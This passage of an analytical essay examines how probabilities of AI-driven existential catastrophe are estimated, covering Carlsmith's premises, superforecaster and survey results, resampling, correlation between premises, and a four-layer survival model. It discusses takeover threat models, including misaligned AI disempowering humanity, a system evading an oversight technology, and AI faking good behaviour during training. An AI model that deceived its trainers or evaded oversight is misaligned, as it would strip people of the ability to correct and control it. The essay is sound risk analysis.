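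On the other hand, a serious incident could prompt product recalls, new laws or international agreements, and a frightening enough failure might lead to bans that seem out of the question today. Nuclear accidents, for example, contributed to large cuts in nuclear power use in countries such as the United States. A slower takeoff leaves more time for such responses. Takeoff speed therefore implicitly affects at least two of the six probabilities, and a forecaster who changes their mind about it should revise all of them that depend on it.

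### The multiple-stage objection

Carlsmith acknowledges that using six premises risks the multiple-stage fallacy. Forecasters may not update fully on the earlier premises, as in the example about institutions, or may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability. A power-seeking catastrophe could also happen even if some of the premises are false, and Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for that.

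Soares (2021) makes the objection much more forcefully in *Comments on Carlsmith's 'Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?'*, a review with Carlsmith's replies inserted. Nate Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group known for its pessimism about AI. Soares argues that if people try to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps, their combined estimate will tend towards 1 in 2ⁿ whatever the subject. That is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% is close to the geometric mean of these two figures, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects the multi-step format.

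The coincidence suggests that the format produced the answer, but there is some evidence against this. Carlsmith also wrote a version with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and the product was again about 5%. If the format were producing the answer, halving the number of premises should have raised it a lot. This evidence is weak because Carlsmith had already settled on the six figures and tried to keep the versions consistent.

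Soares gives the three premises 85%, 95% and 95%, for a 77% chance of catastrophe. To test the objection on himself, he then quickly chose figures for the six-premise version, expecting a lower result. He chose 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. The longer chain lowered his answer by eight points, but he and Carlsmith disagree by about 72 points. Most of that gap must come from different beliefs about AI, as Soares also says. The effect was larger for another reviewer, Daniel Kokotajlo, whose answers to the six premises multiply to 44%, although he put the overall risk at 65%.

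*Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* makes the same complaint about a blogger's division of the argument for AI doom into five stages. Even a 90% chance of things going wrong at each stage gives only a 59% chance that all five go wrong. But 59% is correct if each 90% is conditional on the earlier stages having gone wrong, so the objection needs some reason to think that the later stages should have probabilities above 90%.

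Soares argues that later conditional probabilities should become more extreme. If the future passes through the first few stages of a list that somebody wrote in advance, the thinking behind the list was probably right about the remaining stages too. Carlsmith agrees, and suggests factors that could link the premises, including a fast takeoff, general incompetence, and the possibility that MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky is broadly right about AI.

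Carlsmith thinks a good argument would make such a factor its own premise. He sketches a very short version whose first premise is AGI by 2070 and whose second is that the pessimists at MIRI are right about the risk. This is close to a worldview mixture. He also points out that the difficulty of alignment has no obvious real-world connection to the date of AGI or the quality of society's response. If there is no connection, its correlation with them comes mainly from not knowing whom to believe, as in the earlier two-person panel.

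Dependence matters most between premises 4 and 5. Soares thinks that few AI systems would be capable enough to do a trillion dollars of damage but not capable enough to kill everyone, so a failure that did that much damage would rarely stop there. Carlsmith has some sympathy with this and was considering a higher figure for premise 5. They disagree more about what people would do after a large but survivable failure. Soares argues that COVID-19, which he calls a $10 trillion warning shot about pandemics, did not even end risky research on viruses. Carlsmith finds the example fairly compelling but also cites the strong reaction to much smaller nuclear accidents. He thinks an AI attack that killed 50 million people could lead to research bans and intense international coordination. Soares accepts that it might, but doesn't expect such an attack to happen.

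### Does survival need many things to go right?

Carlsmith also stated the argument in positive terms. In the short version, humanity avoids this kind of catastrophe if APS systems don't become feasible (35%), if they do but alignment isn't much harder (65%), or if neither condition holds but misaligned systems still don't disempower people disastrously (80%). Together these give about a 95% chance of avoiding the catastrophe. The restatement was mainly meant for readers who feel that a low probability always sounds more sensible, and it may help them. It can't correct a multiple-stage bias, because each of the three numbers is 100% minus the original one.

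Soares objects that this version makes survival look easy, since any one of three conditions is enough. With n conditions at 50% each, the answer is pushed towards 1 − 1/2ⁿ, or 98.4% for six. He proposes a chain in which survival needs all of the following:

- at least 20 years to prepare, at 50%
- a technical problem that turns out to be pretty easy, at 75%
- a research culture that takes alignment seriously and is competent at it, at 60%

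The product is a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares offers these estimates as what a suitably modest forecaster might say, not as his own. He wants to show that the same modesty leads to a low chance of catastrophe in one chain and a low chance of survival in the other. Someone who accepted both results would assign 5% to catastrophe and 22.5% to survival, leaving 72.5% unaccounted for.

Carlsmith replies that some arguments really do need many things to happen, and that the skill lies in dividing an argument into the steps it actually has. For example, the stages shouldn't be combined in a forecast that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. He doesn't think his premises leave out routes that carry most of the risk, because nearly any story of AI taking over involves capable systems, a trillion dollars of damage and disempowerment. Three steps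 also seem close to the minimum to him, since AI has to arrive, alignment has to be a real problem, and people have to fail to solve it.

He finds Soares's chain helpful but doubts that survival requires all three conditions. People might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, and a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. If there is still a 20% chance of survival when one or more of the conditions fail, the total chance of survival rises from 22.5% to 38%. If that chance is 50%, the total rises to 61%. Carlsmith's chain is more plausibly a list of necessary conditions, although his probabilities for them may still be too low.

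Soares's estimate of the risk also depends on when AGI arrives. Of the 23% chance of survival he gives, about 15 percentage points come from the possibility that APS systems don't arrive by 2070, and he says he would give much better odds if AGI came after that date. Neither chain shows this dependence clearly, because Carlsmith's argument has a single cut-off and doesn't estimate how the risk changes with the arrival date.

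### What the superforecasters answered

Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment for superforecasters to review Carlsmith's report and make their own predictions. Twenty-one of them, ten classed as AI experts and eleven as non-experts, worked through the premises individually in September 2022. They then discussed the questions with other superforecasters on a shared platform, and Good Judgment collected final forecasts in May 2023. Carlsmith published the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023).

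| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecaster median, September 2022 | Superforecaster median, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasibility | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of the six figures | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
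| Overall estimate | about 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

Carlsmith and the final panel roughly agree about the chance of a trillion-dollar failure. Multiplying the probabilities of the first four premises gives 13.5% for him and 10.4% for the panel. The panel thought alignment was more likely to be hard than Carlsmith did, but also thought people were more likely to avoid large failures. Nearly all of the disagreement is about what happens afterwards. The panel puts the chance that such failures grow into disempowerment at 5%, an eighth of Carlsmith's figure, so it is far more confident that people would correct the problem after a disaster.

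Carlsmith is less inclined to defer to forecasters on the sixth premise, which he sees as largely a question of philosophy and ethics. Replacing the panel's 40% with his 95% raises the product from 0.2% to 0.5%. The results moved him only a little towards lower estimates, because he found few of the written arguments persuasive and wasn't sure how far to trust superforecasters on such long-range questions.

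Good Judgment also put the multiple-stage objection to the forecasters. It asked whether the product of their answers differed significantly from the probability they would have given the whole scenario directly, and in which direction. In the September figures, 13 of the 21 overall estimates equal the product of the forecaster's six answers, give or take rounding. This is poor evidence that these forecasters' direct judgments agreed with the product, because many of them seem to have just multiplied their answers, and an estimate such as 0.000002% is unlikely to have come from intuition.

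Four others gave a clear overall number that differs from their product. Three of these numbers are higher than the product, as the objection predicts, at 5% against 2.8%, 15% against 0.4%, and 5% against 0.007%. One is lower, at 12% against 16%. (The remaining four answers are too vague or incomplete to compare, or average two sets of forecasts.)

The largest gap probably arose because the forecaster gave marginal probabilities instead of conditional ones, rather than because their probabilities were too cautious. They answered 7%, 5% and 6% to the last three premises, and the similarity of these figures to their overall estimate of 5% suggests this mistake. Multiplying marginal probabilities counts the same doubts repeatedly. The forecaster at 15% may have done something similar, with 40%, 15% and 10% for the same premises. If so, the clearest examples of bias in the data come from this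 mistake.

### Why the fivefold gap does not measure correlation

In September 2022 the superforecasters' median overall estimate was 0.3%, while the product of their medians for the separate premises was 0.9%. In May 2023 the median overall estimate was 1%, about five times the product. Because the gap changed direction between the two dates, the 2023 figures don't establish that correlation between the premises makes catastrophe five times as likely as the separate answers imply.

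The covariance identity applies to means but not to medians. The person with the median answer to one premise may give an extreme answer to another, and the gap between the product of the medians and the median of the products depends on the shape of the whole distribution of answers.

There is even a standard case in which correlation has no effect on the median at all. A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Suppose that X and Y are answers to two premises and are jointly lognormal. The logarithm of XY is the sum of the two logarithms, and this sum is also normal. The median of a normal distribution is the same as its mean, and means add up whatever the correlation. Therefore:

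median(XY) = median(X) × median(Y)

Correlation does change the mean:

mean(XY) = mean(X) × mean(Y) × exp(ρσ₁σ₂)

Here ρ is the correlation between the logarithms, and σ₁ and σ₂ are their standard deviations. If both standard deviations are 1 and the correlation is 0.5, the mean of the product is 65% higher than under independence, but the median is the same. Probabilities can't be exactly lognormal, because they can't exceed 100%, but the example shows that a panel's answers can be strongly correlated without any gap between the two kinds of median.

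A better test multiplies each person's own answers together. Twenty forecasters gave figures for all six premises in September 2022, and the average of their individual products is 1.5%. Multiplying the average answers to the six premises instead gives 0.9%, which is also the mean that resampling would produce if it drew each premise's answer from a separately chosen random forecaster. So dependence between forecasters' answers to different premises added about 0.6 percentage points to the average estimate.

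But that result depends on one forecaster, a non-expert whose answers multiply to 16%. Without this person, both calculations give about 0.7%. Carlsmith lists only medians for the final round, in May 2023, so the correlation in that round is unknown. Even with everyone's answers, the test couldn't show whether a forecaster took the earlier premises into account when answering the later ones.

### Two risk figures with different dates and definitions

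Good Judgment also asked the panel about AGI. The panel's median forecasts in May 2023 were a 12% chance that AGI would exist by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. Assuming AGI by 2070, the panel gave a 6% chance that loss of control over it would drive humanity extinct or drastically curtail its future by 2200.

The 40% estimate for AGI by 2070 is half the panel's 80% estimate for APS systems by the same date. Both can be right, because APS systems need to excel only at some set of powerful tasks, while AGI could require more. Carlsmith is unsure whether the definitions differ enough to justify so large a gap.

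The 6% and the 1% are also probabilities of different events. The 1% covers only catastrophes by 2070 in which all six premises come true, and it is reduced by the chance that APS systems never become feasible. The 6% is conditional on AGI, covers another 130 years, and includes catastrophes in which some of Carlsmith's premises are false.

We can roughly compare the medians by treating them as one person's beliefs. A 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and a 6% risk of catastrophe given AGI by then imply a 2.4% chance of both. If all of the 1% risk falls in worlds with AGI by 2070, the risk given AGI by then is 2.5%. The remaining 3.5 percentage points of the 6% would have to come from catastrophes after 2070 or from routes outside the six premises. Multiplying the 6% by the 80% would give 4.8%, close to Carlsmith's original figure, but the 6% assumes AGI and the 80% is for APS systems.

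## Bates's resampled survey: independence tested on real answers

Measuring the correlation between people's answers requires each person's answer for every step. Bates, a health economist who posts as Froolow, collected such answers from 42 people in 2022 for the essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*. The essay deliberately removes the correlation by drawing each step's answer from a randomly chosen person. Comparing the result with the estimate implied by people's own sets of answers shows how much the correlation affects it.

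Bates entered the essay in a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker that offered prizes for arguments that would change its views on AI. The fund estimated a 15% chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives, while Bates's headline figure was 1.6%. The essay later won a $25,000 third prize in a similar contest at Open Philanthropy (Schukraft, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, 2023), though the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries.

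### Six questions and 42 respondents

The respondents came from three websites whose readers often discuss AI risk: Astral Codex Ten, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Fourteen described themselves as at least marginally expert. The questions adapt Carlsmith's premises but assume that somebody has already invented AGI, so the survey has no question about feasibility. An added question distinguishes AI that is out of control from AI that does harm because someone told it to.

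Bates averaged the answers with the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a probability of 80% is odds of 4. For n people, the method multiplies their odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back into a probability:

pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), where o = p / (1 − p)

A single answer of 0% would make the pooled figure zero, so Bates changed 0% answers to 1% and 100% answers to 99%.

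| Question, assuming AGI and all the earlier steps | All respondents | Self-described experts |
|---|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build at first than misaligned ones that look attractive to deploy | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI meets inputs that give it the power to do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
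| It goes on to disempower roughly all of humanity permanently | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the six averages | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Overall risk, asked directly | 23.2% | 39.1% |

The experts' higher total comes almost entirely from the fifth question, about whether people could still contain a misbehaving AI.

The survey also asked when AGI would arrive. Seven people named a date after 2070 and three named 2070 itself. Bates found no significant difference between the risk estimates of people with early and late dates, but with so few late dates only a very large difference would have shown up. (A second essay by Bates is about time.)

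### Drawing each step from a different person

The resampling works as follows:

1. Pick one respondent's answer to the first question at random.
2. Pick an answer to the second question at random, ignoring who gave the first one, and do the same for the other four.
3. Multiply the six answers to get the risk in one simulated world.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times.

If all 42 respondents answered all six questions, their answers could be combined in 42⁶ ways, or about 5.5 billion. Only 42 of those combinations are the full set of answers that one respondent actually gave.

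The geometric mean of odds across the simulated worlds is 1.6%, and the simple mean is about 9.6%. About half of the worlds have a risk below 3%, while about 5% have a risk of 50% or more. Low-risk worlds are common because one low answer makes the whole product low. For example, four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and even a sixth answer of 100% wouldn't raise the product.

The simple mean can be calculated without a simulation, because when the draws are independent, the mean of the products equals the product of the means. Bates later multiplied the six simple averages and got 9.74%, compared with 9.65% in the simulation. With 5,000 random draws, a difference that small could easily be due to chance. Resampling and then taking the simple mean therefore estimates the same number as averaging each step across a panel and then multiplying.

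The method comes from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018). The paradox is that a galaxy with so many stars ought to contain other civilisations, yet nobody has seen any. In a simplified example, the chance of a civilisation arising at a star is the product of nine factors, each somewhere between 0 and 0.2. Using the midpoint of 0.1 for every factor gives a one-in-a-billion chance per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance of it having none is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But if each factor is drawn at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time.

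The average number of civilisations is 100 either way. Uncertainty about the factors produces many empty galaxies and a few crowded ones, which matters if the question is whether the galaxy is empty. With AI, the product is already a probability of catastrophe, and the overall probability is the average of that product. Independent uncertainty about the steps doesn't change that average, so it gives no reason to lower the estimate.

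Sandberg and colleagues assume in this example that the factors are uncorrelated. They also resample published estimates of the real factors, which breaks up each author's set of answers. Yet they mention that results in this field seem to depend heavily on how optimistic the author is.

### Keeping each person's answers together

A commenter on the essay suggested multiplying each person's own six answers and comparing the results with the mixed ones, as in the earlier test on the superforecasters. Bates found that the simple mean of the respondents' own products was about 17.3%, compared with 9.7% for the mixed answers. The geometric mean of odds was about 2.3% for the respondents' own products and 1.6% for the mixed answers.

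The simple means differ by about 7.6 percentage points, so correlation between people's answers nearly doubles the average. This is a large effect for a panel recruited from three overlapping communities, and more than chance would usually produce in a sample of 42. The shares of low-risk and high-risk worlds imply that the simulated products have a standard deviation of roughly 15 points, so the average of 42 of them would typically vary by about 2.4 points.

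Some respondents skipped questions, which makes the comparison less exact. If the calculation leaves out the missing step, that person's product is too high. This could explain some of the gap but probably not most of it. If a quarter of the respondents had each skipped a question with an average answer of 50%, leaving out that step would double their products. The mean expected without any correlation would then rise from 9.7% to about 12%, still well below 17.3%.

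The lowest answers also cluster by respondent. According to Bates, five people gave one answer below 10%, two gave two such answers, two gave three and one gave four, making 19 low answers out of about 250. If these were scattered at random, about 0.3 people would be expected to give three or more, but three people did.

The gap between the two geometric means is much weaker evidence of correlation. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so a plain geometric mean of probabilities would be the same for mixed and unmixed answers, however strongly the answers correlate. Using odds instead of probabilities makes only a modest difference when most of the products are small. Some of the rise from 1.6% to 2.3% therefore probably comes from the missing answers, or from the approximation Bates used because the spreadsheet could not take a 5,000th root.

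There is a bigger discrepancy between the respondents' direct estimates of the overall risk, which have a geometric mean of odds of 23.2%, and their step-by-step answers, which give 2.3%. Bates considered the answers fairly consistent because 23.2% is close to the 18.7% in the table. But the 18.7% is a product of group averages, which can hide inconsistencies in individual answers. Many respondents seem to have given six answers that multiply to far less than their direct estimates, as the multiple-stage objection predicts. A few extremely low products can greatly lower a geometric mean, so the typical respondent's inconsistency may be smaller than tenfold. Even so, Bates acknowledged that almost every respondent put the overall risk above 1.6%.

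### Aida and Bjorn

Another commenter illustrated the issue with two imaginary forecasters. Aida gives each of six steps a 10% chance, so her probability that all six happen is one in a million. Bjorn gives each step 99%, so his is 94%. Someone who trusts them equally could combine their estimates in several ways.

Averaging their totals gives 47%. As with the earlier panel of two, this assumes that one of them is right about everything, so each step that happens is further evidence for Bjorn.

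Averaging the two people's probabilities at each step gives 54.5%, and multiplying six of these averages gives 2.6%. This assumes that each person is equally likely to be right at any step, and that who is right at one step is independent of who is right at the others. In most cases, each is then right on two to four of the six steps. Such a split would be strange if Bjorn is more pessimistic at every step because of a single underlying view of AI.

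Taking the geometric mean of the odds for their totals gives a probability of 0.4%. This method treats both totals as informed judgments about the same event and gives equal weight to the logarithms of their odds. The result is much closer to Aida's view because her odds are a million to one against, while Bjorn's are 16 to one in favour. The steps don't have to be independent, because each person has already multiplied their own answers. However, the method is only appropriate if Aida's million to one reflects real evidence, rather than six rough guesses that happen to multiply to a tiny number.

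Resampling Aida and Bjorn would create 64 equally likely combinations. In 57 of them the risk is below 1%, because at least two answers come from Aida. Someone who thought either Aida or Bjorn was right would put the chance of a low-risk world at 50%, but resampling gives 89%. The claim that about half of the simulated worlds in the survey have a risk below 3% also depends on mixing people's answers.

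The example also helps to explain why the survey's 18.7% turned into 1.6%. Bates attributes the fall to taking uncertainty seriously, but the two calculations also take the geometric mean of odds at different stages. For a single step, Bjorn's odds of 99 to one for are more extreme than Aida's nine to one against, so pooling gives 77%, and six steps at 77% multiply to 21%. If Aida and Bjorn each multiply their own six answers before pooling, Aida has the more extreme odds, and the same opinions give 0.4%.

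### Should the correlation be kept?

Bates calls correlation the essay's biggest limitation and says the method is very brittle when the steps are correlated. For example, if the first AGI is a simulation of a human brain, it might arrive at an unusual time and also be unusually easy to align. But Bates argues that the main conclusion still holds, for three reasons.

A table of correlations between the six questions contains more statistically significant correlations than chance would produce, and more positive than negative ones, but most of them involve the question about alignment difficulty. The shortage of significant correlations among the other questions is only weak evidence that their answers are independent. With 42 respondents, a correlation has to reach about 0.3 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and many weaker correlations can add up. Suppose that the average answer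 to every question is 68%, the standard deviation is 30 percentage points, and every pair of questions has a correlation of 0.25. Each pair would typically fall short of significance, yet to a first approximation the 15 covariances together would raise the average product of the six answers by about 70%.

Bates also merged steps that might be the same step, which left four. The share of very low-risk worlds fell somewhat, and the geometric mean of odds hardly changed. But merging two steps means multiplying each person's answers to them, which doesn't change a plain geometric mean. The headline figure would therefore almost certainly have stayed about the same, however correlated the answers were.

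The third reason is that nobody, as far as Bates knew, had made a strong theoretical case that particular steps are correlated. Carlsmith did suggest some factors that could link the premises. A person's general view of AI could also affect their answers about alignment, damage and disempowerment together, and there is some evidence that experts differ in this way. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a paper on existential risk and economic growth, describes two camps among the experts surveyed in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. One camp sees AI as a controllable tool and gives a low probability of catastrophe, while the other sees it as an uncontrollable agent and gives a high one.

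After comparing the mixed and unmixed results, Bates estimated that correlation might be lowering the answer by about 50%, and considered this acceptable when the uncertainty spans an order of magnitude. That is reasonable if the aim is only to find the right order of magnitude, but the error has a known direction and is large enough to matter in a contest where an estimate below 7% counted as a major change from 15%.

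Mixing the answers can still be the right choice. The commenter who proposed the test suggested asking whether the correlation reflects the structure of the situation or mainly errors in reasoning. Suppose six steps each have a true probability of 70%, and two people know this, but one always answers 20 points too high and the other 20 points too low. Multiplying each person's six answers gives totals of 53% and 1.6%, which average 27%. Averaging the answers for each step first cancels the errors and gives the correct total, 11.8%. The correlation between their answers comes only from their habits, and keeping it more than doubles the estimate.

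The survey can't separate habits of this kind from real disagreements about AI. Both probably contribute, so the best simple average for this panel is likely between 9.7% and 17.3%. The upper end seems more plausible, because people usually give reasons that apply to several steps, whether or not they worry about AI.

Newer models of AI risk also combine expert estimates by simulation. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) ask experts for a most likely value and a range for each part of a risk scenario, such as a cyberattack, and draw random values from the fitted distributions. They note that simple ways of combining the parts of a safety argument often rely on the problematic assumption that the parts are independent. Anyone using such a model could repeat the test applied to Bates's survey by running it once with each expert's answers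 kept together and once with answers mixed across experts, then comparing the results.

### Which average to use

The low headline figure depends on two separate choices, and the choice of average has much the larger effect.

| | Each person's answers kept together | Answers mixed between people |
|---|---|---|
| Aida and Bjorn, simple mean | 47% | 2.6% |
| Aida and Bjorn, geometric mean of odds | 0.4% | 0.1% |
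| Survey, simple mean | 17.3% | 9.7% |
| Survey, geometric mean of odds | 2.3% | 1.6% |

In the survey, mixing the answers lowers the simple mean by a factor of 1.8. Switching from the simple mean to the geometric mean of odds lowers the result by a factor of about six or seven, whether or not the answers are mixed. Even without the independence assumption, the geometric mean gives only 2.3%.

The geometric mean of odds has a good record in ordinary forecasting. Ville Satopää and colleagues found in 2014 that it was more accurate than the simple mean for pooling the forecasts of 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. A later comparison, which gave recent forecasts more weight, used about 850 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and found an average squared error of 0.116 for the geometric mean of odds and 0.122 for the simple mean. The method also gives proper weight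 to someone with inside information. If an outsider says 10% and an insider says either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, the simple mean is about 5% in both cases, while the geometric mean of odds falls from 1.0% to 0.3%.

But these are reasons for using the geometric mean of odds to pool people's considered judgments about one event. The simulated worlds are supposed to be alternatives, only one of which is real, so the simple mean is the correct average. Suppose you win a game if two coins both land on heads. The first coin is fair, and the second is equally likely to be one that lands on heads 2% of the time or one that does so 98% of the time. Your chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, which averages to 25%. The geometric mean of odds gives 9%. If winning pays $80 and losing costs $20, the game is worth $5 on average, but someone who used the 9% figure would expect to lose about $11 and refuse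 to play.

The survey's results rule out 1.6% as the overall probability in this sense, because about 5% of the simulated worlds have a risk of at least 50%, and those worlds alone add at least 2.5 percentage points to the average. The correct average across the simulated worlds is 9.7%, which is below the Future Fund's 15% but far less surprising than the headline figure of 1.6%.

The 1.6% is also sensitive to a few very low answers. When Bates removed the highest and lowest 10% of answers to each question, the geometric mean of odds rose to about 7%. Bates only weakly prefers the geometric mean, and regards the spread of possible risks as more important than any average. If half of all possible worlds are fairly safe and a few are extremely dangerous, finding out which kind we live in could be very valuable. A homeowner facing a 10% yearly risk of fire might buy expensive insurance. But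 if the risk is 50% for houses wired by one careless electrician and 1% for all others, the homeowner should first find out who did the wiring.

This is a good argument for studying the distribution, but the survey provides only part of the information required. It asked for single probabilities, so two respondents could both answer 50% for different reasons. One might think that survival depends on something like a coin toss, while the other thinks that alignment is either easy, with a 1% risk, or hard, with a 99% risk, and doesn't know which. Research into which kind of world we live in would be useful only to the second respondent, but both answers have the same effect on the simulation.

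## Four ways to survive: what happens when safeguards fail together

Carlsmith's premises and Bates's survey questions are steps towards a catastrophe. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, a philosophy paper from 2025, instead list four ways of avoiding one:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop anyone from building extremely powerful AI.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would lead to it.
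- **Alignment:** people build extremely powerful AI, but its goals don't lead it to destroy humanity.
- **Oversight:** some of these systems do have destructive goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four safeguards fail. "Extremely powerful" here means able to threaten humanity's survival, and the period considered is a few thousand years. Destruction includes extinction, near-extinction, and AI dominance so complete that people can no longer make meaningful choices. It doesn't include a world where AI holds political power but leaves people largely free in their personal lives.

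A technical plateau is the extreme timeline in which powerful AI never arrives, so this layer fails whether powerful AI arrives in 2047 or 2147. A cultural plateau depends on societal response, and alignment depends on alignment difficulty. Oversight depends on both, because it needs reliable detection methods and people who will act on the findings. Takeoff speed has no layer of its own, but it affects oversight. Cappelen and colleagues expect recurring periods in which new AI abilities exceed what existing safety methods can handle, and faster progress would probably make these periods more dangerous.

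Writing T, C, A and O for the success of the four layers, the probability of destruction, or P(doom), is:

P(doom) = P(not-T) × P(not-C | not-T) × P(not-A | not-T, not-C) × P(not-O | not-T, not-C, not-A)

Like any chain of conditional probabilities, the formula already allows for dependence between the layers. Cappelen and colleagues illustrate it with five imaginary people, who give each layer the following chances of success if the earlier ones have failed:

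| | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| P(doom) | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.9% | 65.6% |

The paper also considers a hesitant pessimist who gives each layer a 5% to 25% chance of working. It puts the resulting P(doom) at 24% to 81%, but the lower figure should be 32%.

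Cappelen and colleagues consider the strong optimist unreasonable and conclude that P(doom) is at least 5%. They note that even with an 80% chance of a plateau, alignment and oversight together must succeed at least 75% of the time to keep P(doom) below 5%. They consider this demanding, but someone who gives alignment a 50% chance, and oversight a 50% chance if alignment fails, already reaches 75%. As Soares complained about Carlsmith's restated argument, survival looks easy when any one of several conditions is enough.

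### Links between the layers

The paper describes the challenges to the four routes as "structurally independent". A ban is difficult because companies and countries are racing each other. Alignment is difficult because AI systems may compete with people for resources and control. Oversight is difficult because every safety method depends at some point on fallible people or equipment.

But failures with different causes can still be correlated. One bridge may have weak foundations and another rusty cables, yet the same earthquake can bring down both. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that the challenges to alignment and oversight overlap. Fallible people and equipment threaten both, and a system in conflict with humanity would be harder to align and to control.

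Other links could make it less likely that every layer fails. The paper suggests that an early failure of oversight could make a cultural plateau more likely, because accidents could lead to a ban. In one scenario, a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Nobody sees a disaster, so development continues, and in 2040 a stronger system evades the technology and destroys humanity. If the city had been destroyed, governments might have banned further research.

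The strength of this link depends on how people respond to accidents. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, but cars kill over a million people a year and remain legal. Cappelen and colleagues add that a ban on AI would have to last for thousands of years, while none of their examples of learning from accidents has shaped a technology for even one thousand.

A faster takeoff could make a ban more or less likely. In a commentary on the paper, Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred suggest that rapid automation could cause enough social unrest to bring about a ban. Cappelen and colleagues reply that widespread use of AI would also make it harder to give up, and they don't know which effect is larger.

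### One cause behind every failure

Suppose that each of the four layers fails half the time. If the failures are independent, all four fail with probability 0.5⁴, or 6.25%.

Now suppose that there are two equally likely kinds of world. In hard worlds, a common cause makes every layer fail 90% of the time, and in easy worlds every layer fails 10% of the time. The failures are independent within each kind of world. Each layer still fails half the time overall, but the chance that all four fail is much higher:

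0.5 × 0.9⁴ + 0.5 × 0.1⁴ = 32.8%

The formula for P(doom) gives the same answer if the forecaster treats each failure as evidence about the kind of world we live in. The first layer fails with probability 50%. Its failure raises the probability of a hard world from 50% to 90%, so the second layer fails with probability 82%. If the earlier layers have failed, the third fails with probability 89% and the fourth with probability 90%. The product of the four probabilities is 32.8%. A forecaster who enters 50% for every layer is using marginal probabilities, and gets about a fifth of the correct answer.

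The hard and easy worlds match the views of the pessimist and the strong optimist in the earlier table. Someone who gives each view a 50% chance of being right should therefore put P(doom) at 32.8%. Averaging the two estimates for each layer would instead give 50% per layer and 6.25% overall.

A much weaker common cause can also make a large difference:

| Failure rate of each layer in hard and easy worlds | Correlation between any two layers | Chance that all four fail |
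|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 6.25% |
| 60% and 40% | 0.04 | 7.8% |
| 70% and 30% | 0.16 | 12.4% |
| 80% and 20% | 0.36 | 20.6% |
| 90% and 10% | 0.64 | 32.8% |
| 100% and 0% | 1 | 50% |

A correlation of only 0.16 between layers doubles the risk. The effect can be much larger with more layers. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. The probability that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent and 10% if the safeguards always fail together.

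Dung and Mai also examine whether real alignment techniques share weaknesses, by checking seven techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail. Three of the cheapest techniques share nearly all their weaknesses. One trains AI on human ratings of its answers, another trains it on ratings from AI, and the third has a weaker supervisor train a stronger system. All three could fail if, for example, an AI learns early in training to fake good behaviour.

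Two other techniques complement each other better. One has AI systems debate in front of a human judge, and the other changes a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. Only one of the seven conditions, dangerous generalisation, threatens both. It occurs when good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations. These theoretical judgments, which Dung and Mai call exploratory, don't provide a correlation for the calculation. They also concern only the alignment layer, so they don't show whether alignment and a ban would tend to fail together.

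### Grossi's argument from indifference

In *What are the odds?*, a commentary on the paper, Marco Grossi argues that someone with no idea how likely each layer is to work should put P(doom) well above 6.25%.

The argument starts from a difference between the four-layer model and James Reason's usual "Swiss cheese" picture of accident prevention. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes barriers with holes that open and close at random, so that harm occurs when the holes line up. Grossi gives the example of Covid, when governments closed borders, households isolated sick members and individuals washed their hands. Each of these measures could work whether or not the others were in place. In the four-layer model, a layer operates only if the earlier ones have failed. For instance, there is no extremely powerful AI to align unless both plateaus fail.

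Grossi accepts the formula but disputes the 50% for oversight. The best way to monitor powerful AI will probably be to use other AI, which has to be aligned. If alignment has failed, this kind of oversight is impossible. Grossi therefore divides the 50% equally between methods that need aligned AI and methods that don't, and keeps only the second half. Oversight then has a 25% chance of working after alignment fails:

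P(doom) = 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.4%

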